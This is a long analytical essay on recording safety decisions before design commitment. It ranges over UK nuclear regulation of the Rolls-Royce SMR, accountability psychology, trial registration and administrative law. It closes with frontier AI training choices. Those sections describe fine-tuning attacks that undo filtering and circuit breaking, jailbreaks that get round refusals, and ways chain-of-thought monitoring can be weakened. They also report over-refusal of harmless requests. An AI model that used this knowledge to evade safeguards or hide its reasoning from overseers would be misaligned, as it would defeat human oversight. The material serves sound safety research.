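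The two-step option brings the regulator in sooner, which should make design changes cheaper. However, the company only has to show that its reactor is likely to reduce risks to ALARP. It might have a good case for its general approach but no detailed comparison of, say, two ways to cool the fuel pool. ONR will try not to reassess anything it judged adequate in a GDA statement, although it expects to do some limited further checks. A provisional judgement in Step 2 could therefore become hard to reverse. The statement could guard against this by listing the choices for which ONR has seen the rejected options and those for which the company has only promised to provide them.

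The Rolls-Royce SMR is a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor with many factory-made parts. Design work began in 2015, and ONR says that GDA was the first time any regulator had examined the design. ONR's rule for continuing design work applies to decisions the company has made since the assessment began in 2022. But many decisions from the previous seven years may remain in the unfinished design, and the company could explain those with a narrative written later, as EDF and AREVA did.

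World Nuclear News reported in *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses* that Rolls-Royce SMR agreed to submit more than 500 documents in Step 2 alone. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, at the end of that step, ONR had found no significant issues that might prevent a DAC. This is encouraging for the reactor as a whole, but it does not mean ONR had checked the history of every choice.

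ONR's *Active assessments* page dates the start of Step 3 to July 2024. ONR first expected to complete the whole assessment in August 2026 but later moved the date to December. In November 2026, World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reported that the construction company Skanska had completed a demonstrator of a pedestal for the bearings that isolate the plant's structure from earthquakes. These bearings are a key part of the design. If a demonstrator reveals a serious problem only weeks before the planned end of GDA, changing the approach to earthquakes will be much harder than it would have been in 2015.

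The company also has a contract to start designing the first plant for a specific site, Wylfa in Wales. Business News Wales' *Landmark Agreement Secures Next Step for Small Modular Reactors at Wylfa* says this work precedes a final investment decision, so the public company that will build the plant has not yet fully committed. But each drawing for Wylfa that assumes the present design makes that design more expensive to change.

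### Repeating an approved design

When an operator proposes to build a design at a site, ONR will not reassess what it accepted in GDA unless a change to the design, or new information, affects the basis of its judgement. A DAC lasts for ten years. To renew it, the requesting party must review its safety case again and may have to make improvements that have become reasonably practicable.

The policy saves money and can also make plants safer. Builders are less likely to make mistakes on a second identical plant, and operators can learn from the first. Small improvements at each site might produce a fleet of slightly different reactors, each with its own drawings and spare parts.

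But repetition also changes the calculation behind the original decision. In the invented example of a reactor with two cooling pumps in one room, the company had to spend up to £40 million to separate them. After the design freeze, separation cost £60 million, £50 million of it for redesign, so the company could refuse.

Now suppose that it plans to build *n* identical plants and can use the new drawings for all of them. It may refuse only if

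10*n* + 50 > 40*n*

where the amounts are in millions of pounds. For two plants, the cost is £70 million but the limit is £80 million, so the company would have to separate the pumps. An argument that was correct for the first plant fails for a pair.

The regulator could avoid reopening every decision by asking for a list of safety measures that the company rejected mainly because of the cost of redesign. Before the second plant, the company would recalculate only those. It could still argue that a new layout would lose the benefits of repetition, but it would have to quantify them. The recalculation would be much easier if the original record separated the cost of the measure from the cost of redesign.

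### The dispute over proportionality

Many people in government and industry think that Britain already demands too much justification. In February 2025, the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, came out that November. It made 47 recommendations and called for a "radical reset".

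The Taskforce complained of overlapping regulators, laws that focus on process, and decisions out of proportion to the risks. *UK nuclear regulatory reform*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, quotes the Taskforce's description of a "culture of complacency and extreme risk aversion". The Taskforce blamed government, industry and regulators together for creating a cycle of delay and excessive cost, according to *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* from World Nuclear News.

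Two of the Taskforce's recommendations directly concern ALARP. The Taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable, so that companies and regulators could apply ALARP proportionately. It also wanted the safety case to go back to being a document for the dutyholder's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

ONR already agrees with the second recommendation in principle. In its GDA guidance, it tells requesting parties to write safety cases with the future operator's legal duties in mind, and not as a means to satisfy ONR. But a vendor writes the GDA safety case to obtain ONR's approval, often before any operator has chosen the reactor. A short record that engineers wrote while choosing between options would probably be more useful to an operator than a long narrative written for inspectors.

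Soon after the report appeared, the Prime Minister accepted all its recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years. According to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*, the government also published nine principles for applying ALARP and the equivalent environmental test. The government's full response followed in March 2026. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister, Shanks (2026), told Parliament that the government accepted the Taskforce's assessment of the system as "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious", and promised to make it faster while maintaining high safety standards.

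The law firm Reed Smith lists several of the planned changes in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. It also planned an independent panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies HSE's framework for tolerable risk, with a report due by June 2026. Another new law would let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. ONR has until now treated some such concerns as outside its authority. World Nuclear News reports in *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* that the government expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the laws in time.

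GDA continues, and in September 2026 the government directed the regulators to begin assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from X-energy, as World Nuclear News reported in *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

ONR defended its approach to the EPR a year before the Taskforce reported. Its best argument was that the companies could have objected to the cost of the changes but did not. ONR says that EDF and AREVA did not argue gross disproportion during or after GDA, and that NNB GenCo never asked to discuss whether any of the changes it had named was disproportionate. Other regulators had also asked for some of the same improvements.

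The companies may have stayed silent because they believed that the changes were worth the money, or because they thought that arguing with the regulator would take longer than doing the work. The second explanation would support the Taskforce's complaint about culture. EDF and AREVA underestimated the effort during GDA, so they could also have agreed to a change that later cost far more than they expected. By the time they knew the real cost, they might have gained little by objecting.

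Better records would help settle this. ONR has no specific figures for the cost or delay of changing the insulation, and does not know why the company took so long to submit the change. If the company had recorded its estimates for fibre and metal when it first compared them, either side could now calculate whether the cost was grossly disproportionate. Vendors can use such records to challenge excessive regulation as well as to show that they took care.

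ONR's review contains a retrospective argument of its own. ONR says that the hardwired backup protects the plant against cyber-attacks, and that this alone would now be a compelling reason to have it. But ONR describes this protection as a benefit that emerged in the decade after GDA, so it cannot show that the decision was proportionate when EDF and AREVA made it.

A statutory definition of gross disproportion could reduce such disputes, but it might also shorten the period in which a company must adopt a safer option. With a factor of 10, the company planning a single reactor had to separate its pumps if someone raised the problem within 15 months. If Parliament set the factor at 3, the company could refuse after one month. Under a more lenient test, regulators would therefore have to review the design earlier to catch the same mistake.

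## Evidence from experiments, trial registration and law

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on engineering decision records, and the pilot that Stephens and Round reviewed compared one project with two quite different ones. Other fields have also dealt with people who decide first and find reasons afterwards. Psychologists have studied the habit in experiments, medical researchers have tried to prevent it by registering their plans, and courts have had to decide whether to consider reasons given after the decision.

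### Explaining a choice before and after making it

Psychologists describe people as accountable when they expect to have to justify their views to someone else. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested whether accountability works differently once people have taken a position. They asked 325 people about four controversial policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some wrote down their thoughts before rating each policy, while others gave their ratings first.

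The experimenters promised one group complete anonymity. They told everyone else to expect a taped conversation in which they would explain and justify their opinions to another participant. They described this person as liberal, as conservative, or not at all.

Two scorers then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of capital punishment got a 1. Someone who worried about both terrible crimes and wrongful executions, but did not relate the two, got a 3. The averages were:

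| Whom participants expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their listener believed. They seem to have been anticipating objections from any point of view. Once they had taken a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, and they mostly gave reasons why they were right. Taking a position made no significant difference to people who did not expect to face anyone.

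All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they rated the policies, so advance warning did not stop them from defending themselves afterwards. Similarly, a company designing a nuclear plant knows from the start that it will have to submit a safety case, but this may not make its engineers more self-critical if they choose the design first and think about the justification later.

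When participants knew their listener's views and had not yet taken a position, many moved towards those views. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, participants who expected to face nobody averaged 4.8, those expecting a liberal about 5.5, and those expecting a conservative about 4.4.

These effects are real but modest, and even the best group averaged only 2.05 out of 7. Complex reasoning is also not necessarily accurate, since an engineer could write a subtle and balanced defence of a poor choice of tank.

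Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. It should care more about how people reached their judgement than about which judgement they reached. Few real audiences meet all these conditions, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

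*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviews 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports many desirable effects of accountability. But about 83% of this research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, according to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), which describes an experiment on professional regulators. The regulators had to judge a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Those who expected to explain themselves took longer, remembered the facts more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. This gives some support to requiring inspectors to explain their decisions, but it is less informative about designers, because the regulators had no design of their own to defend.

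Other results are less favourable. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 people rated someone's performance, and a supervisor's review did not produce the expected gains in complexity and accuracy. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

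Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, suggest why workplaces may differ from laboratories. Experimenters usually don't tell participants what counts as a good way to decide, so participants choose a method they could defend to almost anyone. Employees often know which procedure their superiors want, and can follow it without thinking much. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that such procedures can turn into "Potemkin-village facades", put up to deflect awkward questions.

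ONR publishes its nine-step optioneering process, so engineers know what an inspector hopes to see. ONR could hardly keep this secret, since companies are entitled to know what the regulator requires. But inspectors and senior managers can avoid saying which option they prefer. If the project manager at the water-treatment works opens the first meeting by praising the large tank, the engineers know which option the manager favours, and the easiest response is to agree.

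### How an early favourite distorts the evidence

A company that asks for reasons before a decision can still get biased ones. People begin to lean towards an option well before they choose it, and then interpret new information in its favour. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found this both in people who started with a preference and in people who developed one along the way, and in both cases the distortion was greater than it was after the decision. A record that predates the design freeze may therefore contain a good deal of rationalisation.

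DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, explains how researchers measure the effect. Participants receive facts, one at a time, about two options, such as two apartments. They rate each fact and say which option they currently prefer. A control group rates the same facts without having to choose, and the difference between the two sets of ratings is the distortion. People usually overrate facts about the option they prefer and underrate facts about the other. They do this even when the facts are identical, as when both apartments have "tasteful, newly renovated interiors".

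Some made-up numbers for the water-treatment works show how this could change a decision. Suppose the supplier's delivery date favours the large tank by 10 points, while a leak study and a staffing review each favour batch production by 6. If the team weighs the evidence fairly, batch production wins by 12 to 10. But if the team shifts each new item by 1.5 points towards whichever option is ahead, the result depends on the order in which the same evidence arrives. If the team learns the delivery date first, the tank takes the lead, the other two items count for only 4.5 each, and the tank wins by 10 to 9. If the team learns the delivery date last, batch production wins by 13.5 to 8.5.

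In the experiments DeKay reviews, changing the order of the facts typically changed the share of people who chose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. Studies of doctors are an exception. In one, early information had no special influence, and in another, doctors gave more weight to later information, although DeKay thinks the design of the studies may explain this.

People distort even precise figures, and paying participants to be accurate has not removed the distortion. Having people study detailed descriptions of the options' features before they started choosing did work. An engineering team could do something similar by agreeing how much a given leak rate or delay matters before anyone names an option. This is another reason to fix the scales and weights of an optioneering study in advance.

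Accountability helps only a little. Russo and colleagues also tested auditors and salespeople, according to a press release from INFORMS, a society for operations researchers (*Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions*, 2000). Both groups distorted information substantially, the auditors less than the salespeople. Accountability reduced the salespeople's distortion somewhat.

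*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people who preferred an option did not look for more evidence in its favour. They were biased only in how they evaluated the evidence they found. A decision record could therefore cite a balanced list of documents and still contain biased scores. A reviewer would learn more by asking a few engineers who don't know which option is ahead to rescore some of the evidence than by checking the list for balance.

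People in the apartment studies also later misremembered the facts in the same direction they had distorted them. So a designer who explains a ten-year-old choice from memory may honestly recall stronger evidence than there was. A record made at the time would at least preserve the figures.

All these experiments are much shorter and simpler than a design project, and most study individuals. Team members who favour different options might correct each other's distortions, but if they all favour the same option, they may make the distortions worse.

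### Clinical trials before and after registration

A clinical trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one of them. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can often report a success. Trial registration prevents them from doing this unnoticed, because they must publicly name the main outcome in advance. Someone running an optioneering study can similarly get the result they want by choosing the weights after seeing the scores.

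*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin compared trials published before 2000 with later ones, because the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened that year and researchers had to start declaring their outcomes in advance.

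| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If none of these was among the two successes, researchers who were free to pick their main outcome could have reported 14 successes out of 25, or 56%, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

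This result is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin could not compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years. Treatment for heart disease also improved over the period, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out two other explanations. Industry sponsorship was unrelated to success, and the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo did not change.

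Registration is easier to do honestly in medicine than in engineering. When researchers register a trial, nobody knows whether the drug works, but engineers usually know which option is quick and cheap before they write their criteria.

Registering a plan does not force anyone to follow it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale, Dale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. On average, an article correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new.

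The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months, and at least one journal published none. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a standard under which researchers should report the outcomes they planned and explain any changes.

The editors of one of these journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that early registry entries are often vague, outdated or wrong, and that the COMPare team ignored later amendments to them. The complaint is reasonable because plans sometimes need to change, but the team did not object to changes that an article disclosed. Engineers could likewise change a criterion when they have good reason to and disclose the change in the final report.

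Registration could have sharply cut the success rate of the heart trials even though researchers often depart from their plans. One possible reason is that these trials were large and publicly funded, so more people were watching. Many of the discrepancies also involved secondary outcomes, which are much less risky to change quietly than the main outcome of a famous trial.

The COMPare team could check trial reports against their registrations because anyone can read a trial registry. A company's decision register is normally private, and ONR has time to examine only a sample of what it receives. Unless someone routinely compares the final safety case with the original list of options and criteria, a company could keep a perfect register and ignore it. Whoever finds a discrepancy also needs the power to act on it. The COMPare team could only write letters, whereas a regulator with a hold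 point could stop the work until the company had explained the discrepancy.

### Reasons that arrive in court

American courts uphold a government agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought preferred shares while the company was being reorganised, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors. The SEC relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not justify the order. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience of how such purchases could harm investors. The Court refused to consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on it when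 it made the order.

The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time basing it on its experience. The Court upheld the new order in 1947. So the *Chenery* rule lets an agency find better reasons, but the agency has to make the decision again instead of having its lawyers defend the old one with new reasons.

The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children. Nine months later, a new Secretary wrote a memorandum with further reasons. The Court held that the department could either elaborate on its original reason or take a new decision, but could not add new reasons to the old decision.

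An agency can also record a false reason at the time of a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said that he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents, including staff correspondence, showed that he had wanted the question long before and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. A timestamp on his stated reason could not have revealed this. The Supreme Court concluded that the reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back to the agency.

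English courts are more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a man who had left Greece with his family applied for housing as a homeless person, saying that relatives there had harassed them. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened. After he challenged the decision, a council officer gave a different reason, that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home even if his account was true. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason and quashed the decision. It said that later evidence may clarify the original reasons and, exceptionally, correct or add to them, but should not fundamentally change them.

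A later case, *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), lists what a judge should consider before accepting late reasons, including whether there is a real risk that they were composed afterwards to support the decision and how long the delay was.

In 2015, Parliament made it harder to win on such grounds. Courts in England and Wales must now normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. A public body that gave a bad reason for a decision can therefore argue that it would have made the same decision for a good reason.

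None of these cases binds a company defending its own design. They concern public bodies, which must exercise the powers Parliament or Congress gave them and often have a legal duty to explain their decisions. The test under section 40 of the 1974 Act is what was reasonably practicable, and a company accused of a crime should be free to prove that with any evidence it has. It would be unfair to convict an engineer for a safe design because the original memo was badly written.

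A regulator reviewing a safety case could still borrow the idea by letting a company clarify a recorded reason but requiring a fresh comparison of the options if the company wants to rely on a new one. The company might well reach the same result, as the SEC did, but the prospect of repeating the work would give it some incentive to think carefully the first time. The rule would also give the company's lawyers an incentive to fill the original record with as many reasons as possible.

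### Reviews written after a commitment

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) comes closer to engineering practice, because it requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and the alternatives, before they decide. *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned the timing of such a study. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, wanted to resume hunting grey whales. In March 1996, the federal fisheries agencies signed an agreement to support the tribe's request for a quota from the International Whaling Commission. They published a draft environmental assessment in August 1997 and signed a new agreement with the tribe on 13 October. Four days later they issued the final assessment, which found no significant environmental impact.

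The federal appeals court for the western states held that the agencies had committed themselves before they studied the consequences. The agencies finished the final assessment before the hunt, but the judges looked at when they had made their promises. The court set the assessment aside and ordered a new one under conditions that would keep it free of the earlier bias.

The same reasoning applies to the water company's study, which would be too late if the project manager had already promised the order to a tank supplier, even if nobody had yet poured concrete.

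The court's remedy had limited effect. The Makah had already killed a whale in May 1999, a year before the judgment. The agencies' new assessment in 2001 again found no significant impact, and they carried out a fuller study only after another lawsuit. A court can order officials to repeat a review, but it cannot easily change which result they want. Courts also usually act after the event, whereas a hold point can stop a company before it signs a contract.

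NEPA became considerably weaker in 2025, when the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, withdrew the regulations that had guided all federal agencies since the 1970s. The *Metcalf* judges had relied on one of those regulations, which barred agencies from using a review to justify decisions they had already made. Agencies now follow their own procedures, many of which are guidance rather than binding rules. The Act still requires them to consider a reasonable range of alternatives.

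In May 2025, the Supreme Court also told judges to interfere less in agencies' environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The Court held that judges should defer substantially to agencies on how much to study, and that the railway's regulator did not have to assess the effects of separate oil drilling and refining projects. It added that a flawed review need not invalidate an approval unless there is reason to believe that a better one might have led the agency to reject the project.

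The case was not about timing, so *Metcalf* remains a precedent in the western states. But a challenger may now have to show that an earlier or fuller review could have changed the result, much as English law has required since 2015. To show this, the challenger would need to know which alternatives the agency had before it committed itself, and what each would have cost at that point.

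## Early choices in training frontier models that limit later safeguards

In the whaling case, the court could date the agencies' commitment from a signed agreement. A company that trains a frontier model commits itself more gradually, as it spends money on computing power for a model that depends on the company's earlier choices. Some safeguards cost little to include before the company spends that money, but adding them afterwards requires restarting the training.

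### From small experiments to release

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, by passing text through a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The architecture is how the parts of this network connect. Developers usually try out architectures and mixtures of training text on small models first, since these cost little to train. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters to see how one safeguard changes with model size. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, and Rathi and Radford could not afford large enough ones, so they studied ordinary medical knowledge instead.

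The developer then selects the training text and starts pretraining, in which the model learns to predict that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They then trained the models on another 50 billion tokens in a shorter stage called annealing, which gave more weight to instructions and specialised subjects.

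Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to good results on set tasks. They use it to train reasoning models, which write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. They also train models to refuse harmful requests. Throughout, they save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at a particular moment.

Staff often use a new model before customers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extra hold points that the company set for itself at this stage, after an earlier security incident and after finding that Astra might be exceptionally capable at cyberattacks. New Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then went through restricted deployment before OpenAI made them more widely available to staff as coding agents.

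The last column below is a rough judgement from how training works, because developers publish little about the cost of each stage.

| Stage | What the developer settles | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiments | Which architectures and data to take further | Another small experiment |
| Data selection | Which text to include | Very little, until pretraining starts |
| Pretraining | The architecture and most of the model's knowledge | Usually another pretraining run |
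| Annealing | Which subjects to strengthen | Repeating the stage from the last pretraining checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning | How the model reasons and behaves | Further training, or a return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Internal use | Who may use the model, and with which tools | A change in access, if the model has done no harm yet |
| Release | Whether outsiders get access to the model or a copy of it | Withdrawing access, which is impossible for copies |

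The start of pretraining is the closest equivalent to a design freeze, although leaving a subject out of the training text is easier to reverse than including it. A company that leaves out virology can add it later by training the model on virology papers, but it has no reliable way to remove virology once the model has been trained on it.

Publishing a model's parameters is harder to reverse than any freeze of a reactor design. Anyone can download and modify the resulting "open-weight" model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

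### An option study for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose a company wants to prevent its next model from helping someone to make a biological weapon. If the team asks "How should the model respond to dangerous questions?", it has already assumed that the model will know the answers. "How should we limit the help the model could give?" leaves four main options:

- filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data
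- remove the knowledge after pretraining
- train the model to refuse
- screen what users send and what the model returns.

The team needs to know how much dangerous ability would remain under each option, including after a deliberate attack. It also needs to know how much computing power each option would require and how much useful ability the model would lose.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first two options. Their filter first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms, and over 90% contained too few to need a closer look. A small model then classified the rest, using computing power equal to 0.83% of what it took to train the main model. In a stricter version, they skipped the second check and discarded every document that failed the first, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

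The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on papers about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred.

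This is a strong result for a small model, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. They think attackers would find good training material harder to get than computing power, and note that the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Anthropic's results are more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

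(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

General knowledge, coding and prose showed no significant drop. But Chen and colleagues tried several filter settings and based this figure on one of them, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. The unfiltered model also knew so little that the test provides little evidence about a frontier model.

Both teams removed whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, so a history book could lose a paragraph about medicine and keep the rest. They measured the effect by estimating how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, removing tokens was equivalent to cutting this power by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. The effect grew with model size. The model lost a little ability in biology and none that they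 could detect in more distant subjects.

The second option, removing knowledge after pretraining, can look as good as filtering until someone retrains the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It beat filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions and did little damage to other abilities, but fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid it. Rathi and Radford tested a different removal method and found that an attacker could reverse it with about a thirteenth of the text needed to reverse token filtering.

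A filtered model can read a dangerous paper that a user pastes into the conversation and answer questions about it. Circuit breaking largely prevents this, which is its one advantage over filtering. Of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tested, combining the two gave the best protection across the attacks, but none withstood fine-tuning and pasted text together.

Refusal training teaches the model not to share knowledge it still has. Users can get round refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat them. The company can keep improving this safeguard late in development. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

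The effect of filtering on refusals seems to depend on the filter. A model may need to recognise a dangerous subject in order to refuse, so filtering could undermine refusals. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's models with tokens removed from their training data refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered ones, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. However, the model with whole documents removed refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

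The fourth option, screening, uses separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous inputs and outputs. It works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because anyone with a copy can leave the classifiers out. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that both classifiers and refusal training are difficult to make robust without harming performance on innocent requests. Screening also takes extra computation every time anyone uses the model. None of these studies gives a figure for how much, but OpenAI says that a different kind of check, monitoring Astra's use of tools for misaligned behaviour, has a "significant compute cost".

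| Option | Main strength | Main weakness | Cost and lost ability | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | Resists retraining | Model can still use dangerous text that a user supplies | Under 1% of training compute for O'Brien and colleagues; slight loss in nearby biology for Rathi and Radford | Needs a new pretraining run |
| Remove knowledge later | Can also block the use of supplied text | Retraining quickly restores the knowledge | Extra training; little lost ability | Still available |
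| Train refusals | Easy to improve late | Jailbreaks, retraining | Extra training; some harmless requests refused | Still available |
| Screen inputs and outputs | Can change after release | Useless on a downloaded copy | Recurs with every use; some harmless requests blocked | Available while the company controls access |

### What the company loses when pretraining ends

The last column of the table implies a large change in price. Suppose a training run costs £100 million and filtering adds 0.83%, or £0.83 million. If the company adds the filter after the run, it must also pay for a second run, so the price rises to £100.83 million, about 120 times as much. With a disproportion factor of 10, filtering is compulsory before the run if it prevents at least £83,000 of expected harm, but afterwards only if it prevents at least about £10.1 million.

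The 0.83% comes from one small study and excludes the work of designing the filter. The figure may be too high for a frontier model, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also depends on the size of the model.

A company that decides to filter its pretraining data halfway through training could filter the remaining text, but the model would keep much of what it had already learned. A company could also filter its pretraining data carefully and then put the same material back during annealing, when specialised subjects get more weight.

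GRAM, a newer method from Anthropic, also has to be in place before training. The developer adds a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, only the virology module changes, and the developer can later delete it. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, including one that keeps the virology module for a trusted laboratory. Filtering the training data would require a separate run for each version.

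GRAM performed as well as data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not used it in any of its commercial models and may never do so. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method, which outperformed filtering when some of the training text was mislabeled. Both methods require the developer to set aside part of the network before it knows whether it will need to remove anything.

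If the company applied safest-first selection before pretraining, it would start with a combination of options, because the four have different weaknesses. It could object that filtering the training data adds too little safety when it already screens every request. But jailbreaks sometimes get past screening, and somebody might steal the parameters and run the model without it. A filtering cost of 1% of the computing bill would be hard to call grossly disproportionate.

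The loss of useful biology is a better objection. A model that knows less virology may be less useful to people who develop vaccines, and Anthropic warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. As a partial solution, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database that a filtered model can consult. Legitimate scientists could then do useful work because a filtered model can still use information it is given, which is also why an attacker can paste in a dangerous paper.

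A company that releases its model's parameters has fewer alternatives to filtering the training data, because it can no longer screen use of the model and others can easily train away its refusals. But *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* warns that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still retrain the model or supply the text that was filtered out. The list of options should therefore also include not releasing the parameters.

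If the company starts its option study after pretraining, it could compare refusals, screening and later removal in its safety case, and correctly reject retraining as too expensive. It would not have to mention that it could have filtered the data before pretraining for less than a hundredth of the price.

### Whether overseers can read a model's reasoning

The chain of thought gives overseers a chance to notice a model planning something harmful before it acts. A company can lose this safeguard through decisions it makes for other reasons.

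*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why monitoring a model's chain of thought can work. A transformer, the standard architecture, passes information through a fixed series of layers to produce each token. The results of later layers can return to earlier ones only as written tokens. Sufficiently long reasoning therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which models usually write in ordinary language because they learned from human text.

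The safeguard is imperfect, since a model may leave out important steps or do a simple but harmful task without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues also list several ways to weaken it:

- Much more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could make the writing drift away from readable English.
- Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it a less accurate guide to how the model reached its answer.
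- Training the final answers to please people could indirectly affect the reasoning as well.
- A new architecture might let the model reason at length without writing.

The architecture is the hardest of these to reverse, because the developer normally chooses it before pretraining. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning overseers cannot monitor, and document the decision if it releases the model. If readability declines during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. They also accept that supervising the reasoning directly might be worthwhile if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

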